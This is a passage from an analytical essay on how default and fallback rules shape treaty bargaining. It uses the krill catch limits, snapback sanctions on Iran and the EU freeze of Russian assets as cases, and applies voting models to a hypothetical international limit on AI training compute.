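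When the members met in October 2025, Norway wanted to replace the fixed trigger with a new system and raise the permitted catch to nearly 1.2 million tonnes a year. Mongabay's *Antarctic conservation summit closes with stalemate on MPAs, krill fishing rules* (2025) reported that members adopted neither that plan nor a measure from the European Union and others to spread the catch again. A draft compromise from the United States also failed. CCAMLR's *Report of the Forty-fourth Meeting of the Commission* (2025) records that many members would have accepted the return of the old ceilings as a temporary solution, but China rejected this as an "outdated path".

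The 2025/26 season therefore had the same rules as the previous one. Fish Focus' *Antarctic krill fishery closes early for second consecutive year* (2026) reported that the fleet's catch again reached 620,000 tonnes, and the fishery closed on 12 August 2026.

The October 2026 meeting didn't change anything either. Norway again failed to win consensus for higher catches, and China and Russia again blocked the protected area, according to UA.News' *CCAMLR fails to agree on marine protected areas and krill rules*. Fishnews' *Россия отстаивала свои интересы на сессии АНТКОМ*, which relays the account of Russia's state fisheries institute, adds that members could not agree on how to distribute the trigger. The 620,000-tonne trigger remains, and in the 2026/27 season fleets can take it in any of the four subareas, first come, first served, as Newsinfo's *Криль оказался между сетями и запретами*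 explains. Talks on the protected area will continue between sessions, according to The Ritz Herald's *Antarctic Commission Ends Hobart Meeting Without New Marine Protected Areas*, which gives the conservation groups' view of the meeting.

| | Overall trigger | Ceilings for each subarea |
|---|---|---|
| Without agreement | stays at 620,000 tonnes | expire |
| Who wanted a change from the fallback | Norway and China, among others | most members |
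| Who could live with the fallback | members that put conservation first | China and Russia |
| Position after October 2026 | in force | no ceilings |

The same members made both decisions under the same consensus rule. The trigger stays in force without renewal, so members that want less fishing can protect it by refusing an increase. The ceilings had to be renewed, so members that wanted more fishing could let them lapse by refusing renewal.

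### What the models explain about krill

Veto player theory predicts both outcomes. Under consensus every member is a veto player, so the trigger stays as long as one member prefers it to the proposed increases, and the ceilings cannot return as long as one member prefers to fish without them. On the ceilings, China resembles the version of state E that wants no limit and so lets the existing one expire.

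The theory also helps explain how a fallback can survive when nobody supports it. In 2025 the United States said that no member liked the status quo. Chile explained that some members wanted to raise the trigger and others wanted more protection. When states dislike a fallback for opposite reasons, a change that pleases one makes the outcome worse for another.

The lapse put pressure on the members that wanted restrictions, as the setter model predicts. In 2024 most of them had insisted on the protected area as a condition of higher catches. A year later most were prepared to adopt a temporary measure without it, and the drafts that negotiators discussed all included a higher limit for Subarea 48.1. China described a similar effect when it explained its refusal to renew the ceilings. It told the 2025 meeting that renewing them again would be "a pointless delay" that weakened the other members'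 willingness to adopt new measures.

But the concessions didn't lead to an agreement, and here the setter model fits less well. Norway, the United Kingdom, the United States, Argentina and Chile all submitted texts, so nobody had a monopoly on proposals. The members also meet every year, so a state that refuses a compromise is stuck with the fallback for only one season and can hope for better terms at the next meeting. Waiting is easier for a fleet that can fish wherever it likes than for governments worried about penguins, but those governments could wait too, because the trigger still capped the total catch. Australia said in 2025 that it was glad members had resisted pressure to raise the trigger.

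Linking issues didn't solve the problem either. The 2024 package offered a larger krill catch in exchange for a protected area, which could in principle have left every member better off. China and Russia apparently valued the extra catch less than they disliked the protected area, or expected to get the catch without it. Bloom and colleagues report that many participants left a July 2024 symposium in South Korea believing that the key countries had reached an understanding. Either the countries' preferences were further apart than they seemed, or some governments had reason to appear more flexible in July than they were in October.

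Members also disagreed about whether the fallback was adequate. Most, citing the Scientific Committee, said that the trigger without ceilings was not precautionary, meaning not cautious enough given how little is known about the effects. China replied that concentrated fishing was normal and that nobody had shown any harm from it. Both sides could cite expert advice. In 2022 the Scientific Committee had treated a limit of 668,101 tonnes for Subarea 48.1 alone, more than the trigger allows for all of Area 48, as based on the best available science. Other members answered that such a limit presupposed both the protected area and a distribution of the catch over smaller areas and seasons. The scientific advice did not settle the dispute because members disagreed about which part of it had to come first.

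The fallback, in which the ceilings expired, became more valuable to the fishing states over time. When the ceilings began in 2009, the fleet caught about 126,000 tonnes a year in Area 48, so letting them expire would have changed little. By 2024 the catch was four times as large, and the ceiling in Subarea 48.1 had been limiting the catch there for a decade. A compute treaty could have the same weakness if its limit of 25 were permanent but a companion rule, such as a cap on the number of large training runs in any one country, needed regular renewal. While few developers could afford runs near the limit, every state might renew the cap without much thought. Once a state had enough chips to exceed the cap, it could end the cap by withholding its consent.

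## Sanctions on Iran and Russia with a fallback chosen to defeat a veto

The states that oppose whaling keep the catch limit at zero by refusing every increase, and China ended the krill ceilings by refusing to renew them. In sanctions policy, governments have sometimes chosen the fallback so that a particular state could no longer benefit from refusing. The UN Security Council did this with sanctions on Iran in 2015, and the European Union did it with Russian state assets in 2025.

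### Sanctions that one state can keep in force

A decision of the fifteen-member Security Council needs nine votes in favour, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it. A permanent member can also use its veto to keep sanctions that have no end date in place, because only a new resolution can lift them. David Caron described this reverse veto in 1993.

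In August 1990, after Iraq invaded Kuwait, the council imposed sanctions on Iraq with no end date. By the late 1990s France, Russia and China wanted to ease or lift them. The United States and Britain disagreed, and the main trade sanctions lasted until May 2003, after an American-led invasion had removed the Iraqi government.

An end date solves this problem by making the sanctions lapse unless the council renews them. But any permanent member can then end them by vetoing the renewal, as Russia did in August 2023 with the sanctions on Mali, although 13 members voted to keep them. A time limit also gives the target a reason to wait instead of complying. Caron suggested instead that a measure include an easier voting rule for ending it. No single member could then prolong or end the sanctions.

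Suppose each of the five states in the compute treaty has a veto. After an accident with an AI model, they agree to cut the limit from 25 to 24, but a year later their ideal points have returned to where they were before the accident. If the cut has no end date, any one of A, B and C can keep it by refusing to lift it, since all three prefer 24 to 25. If it expires after a year, either D or E can end it by refusing to renew it. D and E might therefore accept an emergency cut only if it has an end date, and the other three would know it was unlikely to last.

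### Thirty days to keep the relief

From 2006 the Security Council passed several resolutions against Iran's nuclear programme. In July 2015 Iran agreed with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union to limit the programme in return for relief from sanctions. The council endorsed the deal unanimously, according to the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015).

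Neither of the usual default rules suited both sides. If the council simply lifted the sanctions and Iran broke the deal, Russia or China could veto new ones. If it only suspended them for renewable periods, the United States could end the relief at any renewal, even if Iran had kept its promises. Resolution 2231 lifted the sanctions but added a procedure for bringing them back, known as snapback:

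1. Any state in the deal may notify the council of what it believes to be "significant non-performance". This starts a thirty-day clock.
2. Within the thirty days the council votes on a draft that would continue the sanctions relief. If no member has submitted one after ten days, the council's president must do so.
3. If the council adopts the draft, the relief continues. If it doesn't, the old sanctions apply again as they did before the deal.
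4. If the old sanctions have not returned by 18 October 2025, the resolution expires, the relief becomes permanent and the council stops considering the Iranian nuclear issue.

The second step asked the council to vote on keeping sanctions relief, so Russia and China could vote for relief but could not use their vetoes to preserve it. France, the United Kingdom and the United States could each restore the sanctions alone, by complaining and then vetoing the relief. Germany could complain but had no veto, so it needed one of those three to veto the relief, or at least seven council members not to vote for it. Snapback went further than the reversed vote on euro-area penalties, because one government could both start the process and decide the vote.

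On the compute scale, 24 can stand for the old sanctions and 25 for the relief, with all five states holding a veto. In an ordinary vote to go back from 25 to 24, D or E would refuse and the limit would stay at 25. Under a snapback clause, a complaint from A triggers a vote on whether to keep 25, with 24 as the fallback. A, B or C can then restore 24 by refusing to keep 25, and D and E cannot block the change. Once restored, 24 has no end date, so A, B or C can also stop the others from lifting it, which is Caron's reverse veto.

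### The votes of September 2025

France, Germany and the United Kingdom complained on 28 August 2025, seven weeks before the procedure was due to expire on 18 October. The deadline helps to explain the timing, because a failed vote before it would restore the sanctions, while after it Russia or China could veto any new ones. A government that can start such a procedure has a strong reason to do so before it expires, even if it would rather keep negotiating.

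The three governments first tried to use the threat to bargain, offering to extend the resolution if Iran addressed concerns about its enriched uranium, returned to serious negotiations, and cooperated again with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. South Korea, as council president, introduced the required draft on 8 September but did not schedule a vote while talks continued, according to Security Council Report (2025), an independent organisation that follows the council. Iran signed an agreement with the IAEA the next day. Russia called it serious progress, but France considered it too little.

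In the council's vote on 19 September, only Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia supported continuing the relief, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. Nine members voted against and two, Guyana and South Korea, abstained. A week later Russia and China proposed extending the resolution by six months, to 18 April 2026. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* reports that this also failed, with the same countries on each side. The European governments had offered an extension too, but with conditions, and the Russian and Chinese draft had none. The old sanctions were due to return the next evening, so the Europeans had little reason to give way.

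The relief was five votes short, so the council would have rejected it even if nobody had a veto. The snapback prevented Russia and China from vetoing the return of sanctions. Nine members opposed the relief, which is the number of votes the council needs to impose new sanctions, but Russia and China would have vetoed such a resolution. Perhaps fewer than nine would have supported new sanctions, since letting old ones return is an easier step. Slovenia, for example, said that it had voted against the draft to send the message that "a reset is urgently needed".

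Reuters' *Russian and Chinese push to delay return of Iran sanctions fails* (2025) reported that the sanctions were due to return at 8 p.m. in New York on 27 September. They include an arms embargo, a ban on trade in missile technology and a freeze on certain assets.

### Sanctions without a working committee

Russia and China deny that the sanctions came back. After the vote on the extension, the Russian representative said, "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback." The two governments argue that the United States left the deal in 2018 and that the Europeans broke their own commitments, so none of them had the right to complain. According to a letter that the United Nations (2025) circulated before the votes, the process must begin with a referral of the dispute under the deal itself. The United Kingdom replied that a participant only has to notify the council of what it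 believes to be significant non-performance.

If the complaint was invalid, the fourth step applied instead of the third, and the resolution expired on 18 October 2025. Iran still takes this view. Tehran Times' *Iran rejects UN Sec. Gen.’s report on expired resolution 2231* (2026) describes a letter of 2 December 2026 in which Iran's envoy objected that the Secretary-General no longer had authority to report on the resolution. The drafters had provided two fallbacks, and each side could rely on one of them because Resolution 2231 gave nobody the job of deciding whether a complaint was valid.

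The UN Secretariat sided with the three European governments. It considers that the sanctions returned on 27 September 2025 and has put the list of sanctioned people and companies back online, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*. The committee that oversees the sanctions, known as the 1737 Committee after the resolution that created it in 2006, also formally exists again. It consists of the council's fifteen members, but Russia and China have blocked the appointment of a chair. In September 2026, The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* reported that the committee could not do any work.

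The council can still meet on Iran because the veto doesn't apply to questions of procedure. The United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions* records that in March 2026 eleven members voted to hold a meeting on the sanctions, with Russia and China against and Pakistan and Somalia abstaining. On 17 September the United States asked the council to extend the mandate of the panel of experts that monitors the sanctions. The vote was again eleven to two with two abstentions, but this was a question of substance, so the Russian and Chinese votes defeated the proposal.

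The panel was vulnerable because its mandate had an end date and needed renewal, as the krill ceilings did. Russia used the same weakness in March 2024, when its veto ended fourteen years of expert monitoring of the sanctions on North Korea. The Iran sanctions continue unless the council ends them, as the krill trigger does, and The Citizen's *UN faces contentious Iran nuclear vote ahead of General Assembly* points out that the committee has no fixed term either. The veto of the Iran panel had little immediate effect because the panel had never started work. NDTV's *Russia, China Veto US Proposal At UN On Iran Sanctions Monitoring* (2026) reported that the Secretary-General had proposed members but they were never approved, and diplomats told The National that Russia and China had rejected eight candidates in April.

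Russia and China could not veto the return of the sanctions, but they could still veto measures to monitor them. Liberia proposed a temporary arrangement in which the Secretariat would report to the council. The Western governments could also set up a monitoring team outside the UN, as they did for North Korea.

### Renewing the sanctions on Russia every six months

The European Union froze the assets of Russia's central bank after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. About €210 billion of these assets is in the Union, most of it at Euroclear, a Belgian company that holds securities for banks and governments. The freeze and other measures against Russia lasted six months at a time, and all 27 members had to agree to each extension (Swedish Institute for European Policy Studies [SIEPS], 2025).

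Because the sanctions lapsed unless members renewed them unanimously, any member could end them by withholding its vote. A government that minded a lapse less than the others could ask for something in return for its vote, much like state E in the comparison of default rules. In January 2025 Hungary held up a renewal until the European Commission issued a statement on energy security. In March the governments dropped several people from the separate list of sanctioned individuals after Hungary had objected to extending it. These concessions were small compared with the value of the sanctions, which suggests that Hungary didn't want them to collapse, or that the other members doubted it would go that far. But each concession secured only one renewal, since Hungary could use its veto again six months later.

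The fallback became more dangerous in late 2025, when the Commission proposed a "reparations loan" to Ukraine based on the frozen assets. If one member later vetoed a renewal, the assets would have to go back to Russia, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) explained, and Belgium feared that it would then have to bear the cost. The members could perhaps have accepted a lapse that only ended a sanction, but losing the security for a loan was much worse, so each member's veto became more valuable.

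### A freeze that needs no renewal

On 12 December 2025 the Council of the EU adopted *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2600*, a separate ban on any direct or indirect transfer of the central bank's assets, with no expiry date. The regulation rests on Article 122(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, an emergency clause for economic difficulties that allows a decision by qualified majority, so Hungary and Slovakia opposed it but could not stop it. A week later the leaders chose to finance Ukraine through joint borrowing instead of the reparations loan, but the ban stayed in place.

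The ban is formally temporary. It ends when Russia has stopped the war and paid enough reparations for Ukraine to rebuild without economic harm to the Union, and when Russia's actions have "objectively ceased" to threaten the Union's economy with severe difficulties. The Commission must review the regulation every year, starting by 31 December 2026. But to wind the measures down, the Council must amend the regulation, which it can do only on a proposal from the Commission. A government that believes Russia has met the conditions therefore has to persuade the Commission and then a qualified majority of at least 15 of the 27 members with 65% of the population.

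If the compute treaty's strict limit of 24 lapsed every six months unless all five states renewed it, either D or E could end it at any renewal. Under a rule modelled on the regulation, 24 would stay in force until the technical body proposed loosening it and four states agreed. E's refusal would then have no effect, and D and E together would have only two of the four votes they needed. Any two of A, B and C could keep the limit by withholding their votes. The technical body could also keep it by proposing nothing, even if all five states wanted it loosened.

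| Measure | If there is no agreement | Who can end it by refusing | Who can keep it by refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN sanctions on Iran since September 2025 | continues | nobody | any permanent member |
| UN panel of experts on Iran | lapses | any permanent member | nobody |
| EU freeze under the sanctions rules | lapses after six months | any of the 27 members | nobody |
| EU ban on moving the assets | continues | nobody | the Commission, or a blocking minority of members |

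The ordinary sanctions on Russia still need unanimous renewal, so a single member can end them. The European Commission presented the ban as a complement to those sanctions with a different purpose, protecting the Union's economic stability. The recitals, which give the Council's reasons for the regulation, therefore focus on costs, including more than €365 billion of government support for energy bills between 2022 and 2024 and the damage Russia could do if it spent the returned money on sabotage and other hostile acts in Europe.

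*From Security to Economics* (2025), an article on the constitutional law site Verfassungsblog, rejects this reasoning. It argues that the ban is still mainly foreign policy, which requires unanimity, so the Council exceeded its powers by using an economic clause. The objection matters for any treaty with a strict procedure for one subject and an easier one for another, because a majority can remove a veto by reclassifying the measure. In the compute treaty, a majority that could not lower the limit might relabel the change as a new method of counting training compute, if the parties could revise the method with fewer votes.

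A court can then become a veto player. Russia's central bank asked the General Court of the European Union on 27 February 2026 to annul the regulation, and Global Sanctions' *Russian Central Bank begins EU Court challenge to regulation freezing its assets* (2026) lists the case as T-150/26. According to Interfax's *CBR challenges regulation blocking its assets in EU court* (2026), the bank complained that the regulation blocks its assets indefinitely and denies it judicial protection. The regulation bars courts in the EU from enforcing judgments over the ban that the bank wins elsewhere, but it leaves room for some judicial review. If the court annulled the regulation, the assets would presumably stay frozen under the ordinary sanctions, and each member state would regain its veto over the freeze.

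### Enforcing a fallback that a great power rejects

Russia disputes the legality of both measures, but this weakens the UN sanctions on Iran much more than the freeze on Russia's own assets. Those assets are in the European Union, mostly in one Belgian company, and the governments that imposed the freeze can enforce it without Russia's help. An arms embargo on Iran works only if the countries that might trade arms with Iran respect it. Britain has accused Russia of obtaining Iranian-designed drones for its war in Ukraine.

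The support of other states matters too. The United States had already tried to use the snapback in August 2020, two years after leaving the deal. Thirteen of the fifteen council members disputed its right to complain, the council never voted on a draft, and the Secretary-General declined to act while the legal position was uncertain. Washington announced that the sanctions were back, but almost nobody applied them, and the next administration withdrew the claim in 2021. Although the rules allowed one permanent member to restore the sanctions, the outcome depended on whether other governments and the Secretariat accepted the complaint. The comparison with the three European governments is imperfect because they had stayed in the deal, which also made their legal case stronger.

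It is harder to say whether the restored sanctions have changed Iran's behaviour, because Israel and the United States had bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025 and a wider war followed in 2026. The head of the IAEA told the council in October 2026 that Iran still had not given inspectors the access they needed to verify its declared uranium, including 440 kilograms of highly enriched material (News, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access*, 2026). The snapback restored the sanctions but not the inspections, which require the consent of the country being inspected.

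A compute limit would be harder to enforce than either set of sanctions, because the state that denies the fallback has taken effect may be the one that has to obey it. Suppose a complaint from A returns the limit from 25 to 24, and E, which has the chips and the data centres, insists that the complaint was invalid. E can keep training models at 25 on its own territory. The other four can stop selling it chips, just as the Union can keep Russian money frozen, but they cannot apply the limit inside E. A snapback clause would be more reliable if the fallback included measures that the complaining states could carry out themselves, such as export controls, and if the inspectors' mandate did not expire during the dispute.

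## Repeated votes and a limit that loosens as algorithms improve

A conference of the parties meets repeatedly, so if a limit stays in force until the parties replace it, the limit they adopt at one meeting becomes the reversion point at the next. A state voting on a limit is therefore also voting on the next meeting's fallback. Economists call this an endogenous status quo.

Repeated voting changes the value of winning a vote. With a limit of 25 and three votes enough to change it, A could obtain its ideal point, 23, which then becomes the fallback at the next meeting. If E makes the proposal at that meeting, C will accept anything up to 25, so E restores the old limit. A has then had its ideal point for one year.

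### Holding back because someone else will propose next

*A Dynamic Theory of Collective Goods Programs* (Baron, 1996) models a legislature that decides by majority on the size of a continuing programme, such as a public pension. Legislators make proposals in sequence, and each session starts from the programme last enacted. The programme can expand or shrink for a while, but it ends up at the median legislator's ideal point. Before then, legislators may choose a status quo that limits how much a later legislature can change.

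A small calculation with the five states shows why. Suppose there are two meetings and each state's loss is the square of its distance from its ideal point, so that two steps are four times as bad as one. A proposes at the first meeting. At the second, E proposes with probability p, and otherwise A does again. If A sets the limit at 24 − d, where d is the distance below C's ideal point, C will accept anything up to 24 + d at the second meeting, and E will take all of it. A's expected loss is

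(1 − d)² + p(1 + d)² + (1 − p)(1 − d)²

This is smallest when d = 1 − p, so A should propose 23 + p. A proposes 23 if it is sure to keep the right to propose (p = 0), 23.5 at even odds, and 24, the median's ideal point, if E is certain to propose next (p = 1). A moderates its proposal because its loss grows with the square of distance. If the loss grew only in proportion to distance, A would propose 23 at any p below 1.

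E has the same reason for restraint. If E proposes first and thinks A has a 75% chance of proposing next, the same calculation gives 24.5. Although E wants the loosest limit, it would then propose one stricter than the 25 in force, because a limit nearer to C's ideal point leaves A less room to move it toward its own.

Buisseret and Bernhardt (2016), in *Dynamics of Policymaking*, study such choices when the veto holder may change too. Their model has two dates, and an election between them may replace the proposer, the centrist who can veto its proposals, or both. Today's proposer holds back if the next proposer and veto holder will probably want to move policy in the same direction, whether or not it expects to like that direction. If it expects a friendlier veto holder, it wants to keep that person dissatisfied with the status quo, since someone who is already fairly content won't accept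 a large change. If it expects hostile successors, it wants the next veto holder to be fairly content, so that the next proposer can't pass a large change. If the next proposer and veto holder will probably disagree, little will pass later, so today's proposer moves policy as far as the current veto holder will accept.

They find both kinds of restraint in British history. In 1969 left-wing Labour members who wanted to abolish the House of Lords helped defeat their own government's attempt to reform it, because a reformed chamber might have lasted longer. In 1867 a Conservative government extended the vote to much of the working class, which one historian says postponed further reform for nearly 20 years. Neither example proves that the politicians made this calculation, but both groups acted against what they seemed to want at the time.

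### Refusing a change that a state currently prefers

Looking ahead can also stop states from agreeing when they want the same thing. Dziuda and Loeper (2016), in *Dynamic collective choice with endogenous status quo*, analyse bargaining between players whose preferences change over time while the last agreement stays in force until they reach a new one. The players disagree more often than they would if the fallback were fixed from outside, and they may stop agreeing altogether. Even players with very similar preferences can stop agreeing if they are patient enough.

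Dziuda and Loeper (2011), in a working paper of the same title, explain the mechanism with two players and two policies. In treaty terms, two states choose each year between a strict limit and a loose one, and both must agree to switch. Events shift both states' preferences in the same direction. On average, one state strongly favours the strict limit and the other favours it very slightly. If each voted for whichever limit it preferred that year, they would vote for different limits 34% of the time. When both look ahead and give next year 95% as much weight as this year, they vote for different limits 77% of the time.

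The lukewarm state defends the loose limit although it leans slightly towards the strict one. The fallback matters only in years when the two states disagree, and in all those years the lukewarm state wants the loose limit. It therefore gives up the loose limit only when it strongly prefers the strict one at that moment. The other state becomes equally reluctant to give up the strict limit. Each state's stubbornness makes the status quo last longer, so both care more about which limit is in place and become more stubborn still.

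D has the same problem with an emergency cut to 24 that has no end date. If an accident moved D's ideal point to 24.4 for a year, a limit of 24 would be 0.2 of a step closer to that point than 25 would be. But it would be one step further from D's ideal point than 25 in every later year that A, B or C refused to raise it.

The voting rule determines how strong this effect is. Under simple majority it disappears, because the median state, C, decides changes in both directions and can agree to tighten the limit knowing that it can vote to loosen it later. Under the four-vote rule, tightening requires D's support and loosening requires B's. Under unanimity the decisive states are E and A, which are further apart, so each has more to fear from the other. A high threshold blocks some changes directly and also makes the decisive states more reluctant to accept the rest.

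A rule that makes it easy to tighten a limit and hard to loosen it can therefore backfire. In one of Dziuda and Loeper's examples, a majority of three players can adopt the strict policy, but returning to the loose one takes all three. The median player leans towards the loose policy. If a simple majority could make either change, the loose policy would be in force 69% of the time. The lopsided rule would reduce this to 55% if everyone voted on current preferences. If players look ahead, it raises the figure to 99.96%, because the median player almost never agrees to a change that the strictest player could then make permanent. The effect is this large partly because the model has only two policies, whereas states choosing a number could tighten a little at a time. But if a treaty lets limits only go down, its hesitant members are likely to resist the first reduction.

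Dziuda and Loeper conclude that expiry dates can help, because if a decision lapses and the same fixed fallback applies each time, today's vote does not affect tomorrow's bargaining position and the players can vote for what they currently want. This supports an end date for the emergency cut, but it does not support letting the whole limit lapse, because their model has no outcome that every player regards as far worse than both policies.

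### One proposer and several rounds

A and E hold back in these examples because they may not be the next to propose. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* models a single proposer with a fixed number of rounds before a deadline. In each round voters choose between a new proposal and the result of the round before, and only the last result takes effect. Although the voters foresee everything that will follow and the proposer can't commit to any later offer, the proposer still gets its favourite outcome, or very nearly, provided that from any other outcome it can find a change that both it and enough voters prefer.

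An example in *Legislative Bargaining with Reconsideration* (Diermeier and Fong, 2010) shows where this power comes from. Three members divide ten dollars by majority vote, starting from a division of 3, 3 and 4, and the first member makes all the proposals. With a single vote, the proposer offers 7, 3 and 0, and the second member accepts because it loses nothing. With exactly two votes, the proposer can offer 7, 3 and 0 at the first. The third member knows that rejecting this would only lead to the same division at the second vote, so it gets nothing either way. Indifferent members vote yes in this model, so the third member accepts. At the second vote it has nothing to lose from 10, 0 and 0 either, so it accepts again and the proposer takes everything.

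Diermeier and Fong then remove the fixed last vote, so the proposer will very probably be able to reopen any decision, which weakens the proposer. The second member now refuses a division of 7, 3 and 0, because a third member with nothing would then help the proposer take the second member's share. The final division is 4, 3 and 3. A treaty conference has a closing day, which works like a last vote, but it can reopen a persistent limit at its next meeting. A permanent proposer there would therefore probably have less power than in the model with a deadline.

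Voting on the compute limit alone also restrains the proposer. If the limit lies between the proposer's ideal point and the median voter's, no majority will move it to a position the proposer prefers. If the limit is 24, for example, A can't tighten it under simple majority in any number of rounds. This restraint disappears once A can attach money, chips or other benefits to the proposal. A proposer without a vote of its own then needs n/(n − q) rounds, rounded up, where n is the number of voters and q is the number of votes required. With five voting states, that means three rounds if three votes are required and five rounds if four are required.

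The formula gives no answer when q equals n. The result does not apply under unanimity, or under any rule that requires one particular state's agreement, because the proposer can never leave that state out of the majority and take its share. Consensus protects states in the same way if each is willing to object. A qualified majority does not protect them, because it only means the proposer needs more rounds, which a chair running a long final session could well have.

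### How a fixed number loosens

So far the limit has changed only when states voted to change it, but its effect can change while the number stays the same. Algorithmic progress, meaning better training methods, lets developers reach the same ability with less compute. Suppose a state chose 25 as its ideal point because of what a model trained with 10^25 FLOP could do. Once developers can build an equally capable model with 10^24 FLOP, a state with the same concerns will want a limit of 24.

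This section assumes that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability threefold each year. Three is about 10^0.48, so every ideal point falls by about 0.48 a year and by a full step in about two years. The parties initially agree on a limit of 25, which is C's ideal point at the time, and leave it there.

| State | Ideal point at the start | Ideal point about two years later |
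|---|---|---|
| A | 24 | 23 |
| B | 24.5 | 23.5 |
| C | 25 | 24 |
| D | 26 | 25 |
| E | 27 | 26 |
| Limit in force | 25 | 25 |

The last column contains the states' ideal points from the earlier examples. These states could therefore have come to disagree without any change in their attitude to risk, because the limit they had agreed on came to permit more as algorithms improved.

| Votes needed | Core at the start | Core two years later | Limit A can obtain two years later |
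|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 25 only | 24 only | 23 |
| 4 of 5 | 24.5 to 26 | 23.5 to 25 | 25 |
| 5 of 5 | 24 to 27 | 23 to 26 | 25 |

At the start, no proposal could defeat the limit of 25 under any of the three rules. Two years later, a simple majority can tighten it, and under the four-vote rule it is secure only until further algorithmic progress takes D's ideal point below 25.

### Who gains from drift

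The states that want the loosest limits gain at first. D started out wanting 26, and after two years a limit of 25 permits what 26 did at the start. For about four years, the limit's effect moves closer to what E originally wanted. Both states benefit without having to propose anything, and neither has any reason to agree to an update in the meantime.

Callander and Martin (2016), in *Dynamic Policymaking with Decay*, separate this kind of change, which they call drift, from decay, which makes a policy worse for everyone. Their example of drift is a minimum wage fixed in dollars. Inflation erodes it, workers lose what employers gain, and the two sides' representatives can't agree to restore it. They argue that drift strengthens gridlock because the prospect of it makes compromise less attractive. Their example of decay is the arrival of the car. Existing traffic rules were inadequate, thousands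 of children died, and everyone agreed that the rules had to change but disagreed about how.

A loosening compute limit starts as drift and ends up closer to the second case. After a little over four years, E's ideal point has also fallen below 25, so all five states want a lower number and a strict proposer has the advantage described in the setter model. A loose proposer has no such advantage, because no state will vote to raise a limit it already considers too high.

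Drift can also lead a strict proposer to ask for a looser limit than it wants. Suppose three votes are enough to change the limit, A will make the proposals both now and in two years, and A counts only the limits adopted on those two occasions. If A takes its ideal point of 23 now, C's ideal point will have fallen to 23 by the second vote. C will then refuse any change, leaving A a full step above its new ideal point of 22. If A asks for only 23.5 now, C will later accept 22.5, and A will be half a step from its ideal point both times. If A's losses grow with the square of distance, it prefers this to being at its ideal point now and a full step away later. Buisseret and Bernhardt call this stepping back to leap forward. Here, algorithmic progress takes the place of the election in their model.

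### Decay that hurts every state

Some parts of a compute treaty could decay as traffic rules did. A method for counting training compute might become so outdated that it catches harmless models and misses dangerous ones, which no party wants. Callander and Martin show that a proposer can use such a fault to change the limit as well.

Their model has one proposer and one voter, who bargain repeatedly. A policy has a position, on which the two disagree, and a quality, which both want to be high and which falls at a constant rate until they pass a new law. The proposer offers to restore the quality and shift the position in the same text. If the voter dislikes distance in proportion to its square, the position after t years is

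x = √(λt/α)

where x is the distance from the voter's ideal point, λ is the yearly loss of quality and α is the weight the voter gives to distance. The formula applies until the policy reaches the proposer's ideal point and stays there.

Suppose the limit is 24, C's ideal point, and a change needs three votes. In the ordinary setter model, nobody can change it. Now let the counting method decay, with α = 1 and λ = 0.25. After a year, C is willing to accept half a step in either direction in return for a new method. If A is the only proposer, the limit falls to 23.5 after one year and reaches 23 after four. If E is the only proposer, the limit rises to 24.5 after one year and 25 after four. Unlike drift, decay helps a proposer whichever way it wants to move the limit.

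C loses through a series of votes, each of which is the right choice for it at the time. Callander and Martin show that C can't credibly threaten to hold out, even though A also suffers from a bad counting method. If C kept refusing, the method would eventually become so bad that C would accept A's ideal point to replace it. Both states know this, so the threat fails from the first vote. Both might prefer to settle permanently on a compromise between 23 and 24, but A can't promise to stop asking for more at the next meeting.

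Because a treaty can bind later meetings more firmly than one legislature can bind the next, the drafters could require the parties to vote on the counting method separately from the limit. A could then no longer trade one for the other in a single text. It could still refuse to propose a new method until C gave way on the limit, so the separation would work better if any state could propose the method.

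The model's smooth bargaining also depends on both sides noticing the decay at the same time. When the voter sees it first, the proposer has to guess how much the voter will concede and sometimes asks for too much, so the fault remains. Callander and Martin find that this is more likely when decay arrives slowly, so a gradual crisis can build up where a sudden one would get an immediate response. Governments that host the leading AI developers would probably learn before the others that a counting method had stopped working, and a pivotal state among them could use that knowledge to get better terms.

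### What depends on the pace

The pace of algorithmic progress determines when the limit leaves the core. The table shows how long a limit of 25 lasts before enough states want to tighten it, counting from the start of the five-state example.

| Yearly saving in compute | Yearly fall in ideal points | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 0.30 | at once | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |
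| Threefold | 0.48 | at once | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| Tenfold | 1 | at once | 1 year | 2 years |

At any positive pace of progress, a higher voting threshold keeps an outdated limit in place for longer, so the order of the columns doesn't change. The pace does affect the size of the first reduction. Under the four-vote rule, if A proposes a year after D's ideal point passes 25, A can get a limit of 24.4 when progress is twofold a year and about 24 when it is threefold. Slower progress therefore means a longer wait for a smaller reduction. With decay, a proposer reaches its ideal point in time αd²/λ, where d is now the distance between its ideal point and the voter's, so it takes half as long if the counting method deteriorates twice as fast.

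These figures assume that every state lowers its ideal point at the full rate of progress. If society's growing ability to cope with AI, which Erben and colleagues mentioned, offsets 0.2 of a step a year, a threefold annual saving lowers ideal points by only 0.28 of a step a year, and the four-vote rule protects a limit of 25 for about three and a half years instead of two. States might also adapt at different speeds. If E adapted as fast as algorithms improved, its ideal point would stay at 27, and it would block a stricter limit indefinitely under unanimity.

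The fallback could follow algorithmic progress instead of staying at 25. Dziuda and Loeper note that some countries already tie pensions to inflation or life expectancy, so the default changes without a vote. For compute, a schedule that tightened the limit by 0.48 a year would match progress only if the forecast were right. If the real saving were twofold a year, after four years the limit would be 0.7 of a step stricter than C wanted, and under unanimity A could block a correction. If the saving were tenfold, the limit would be two steps too loose. An index based on measured progress would avoid both errors, but the parties would have to agree on who measures it, and that body would in effect be choosing the fallback.

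## Exit, unilateral action and disputes over what the fallback is

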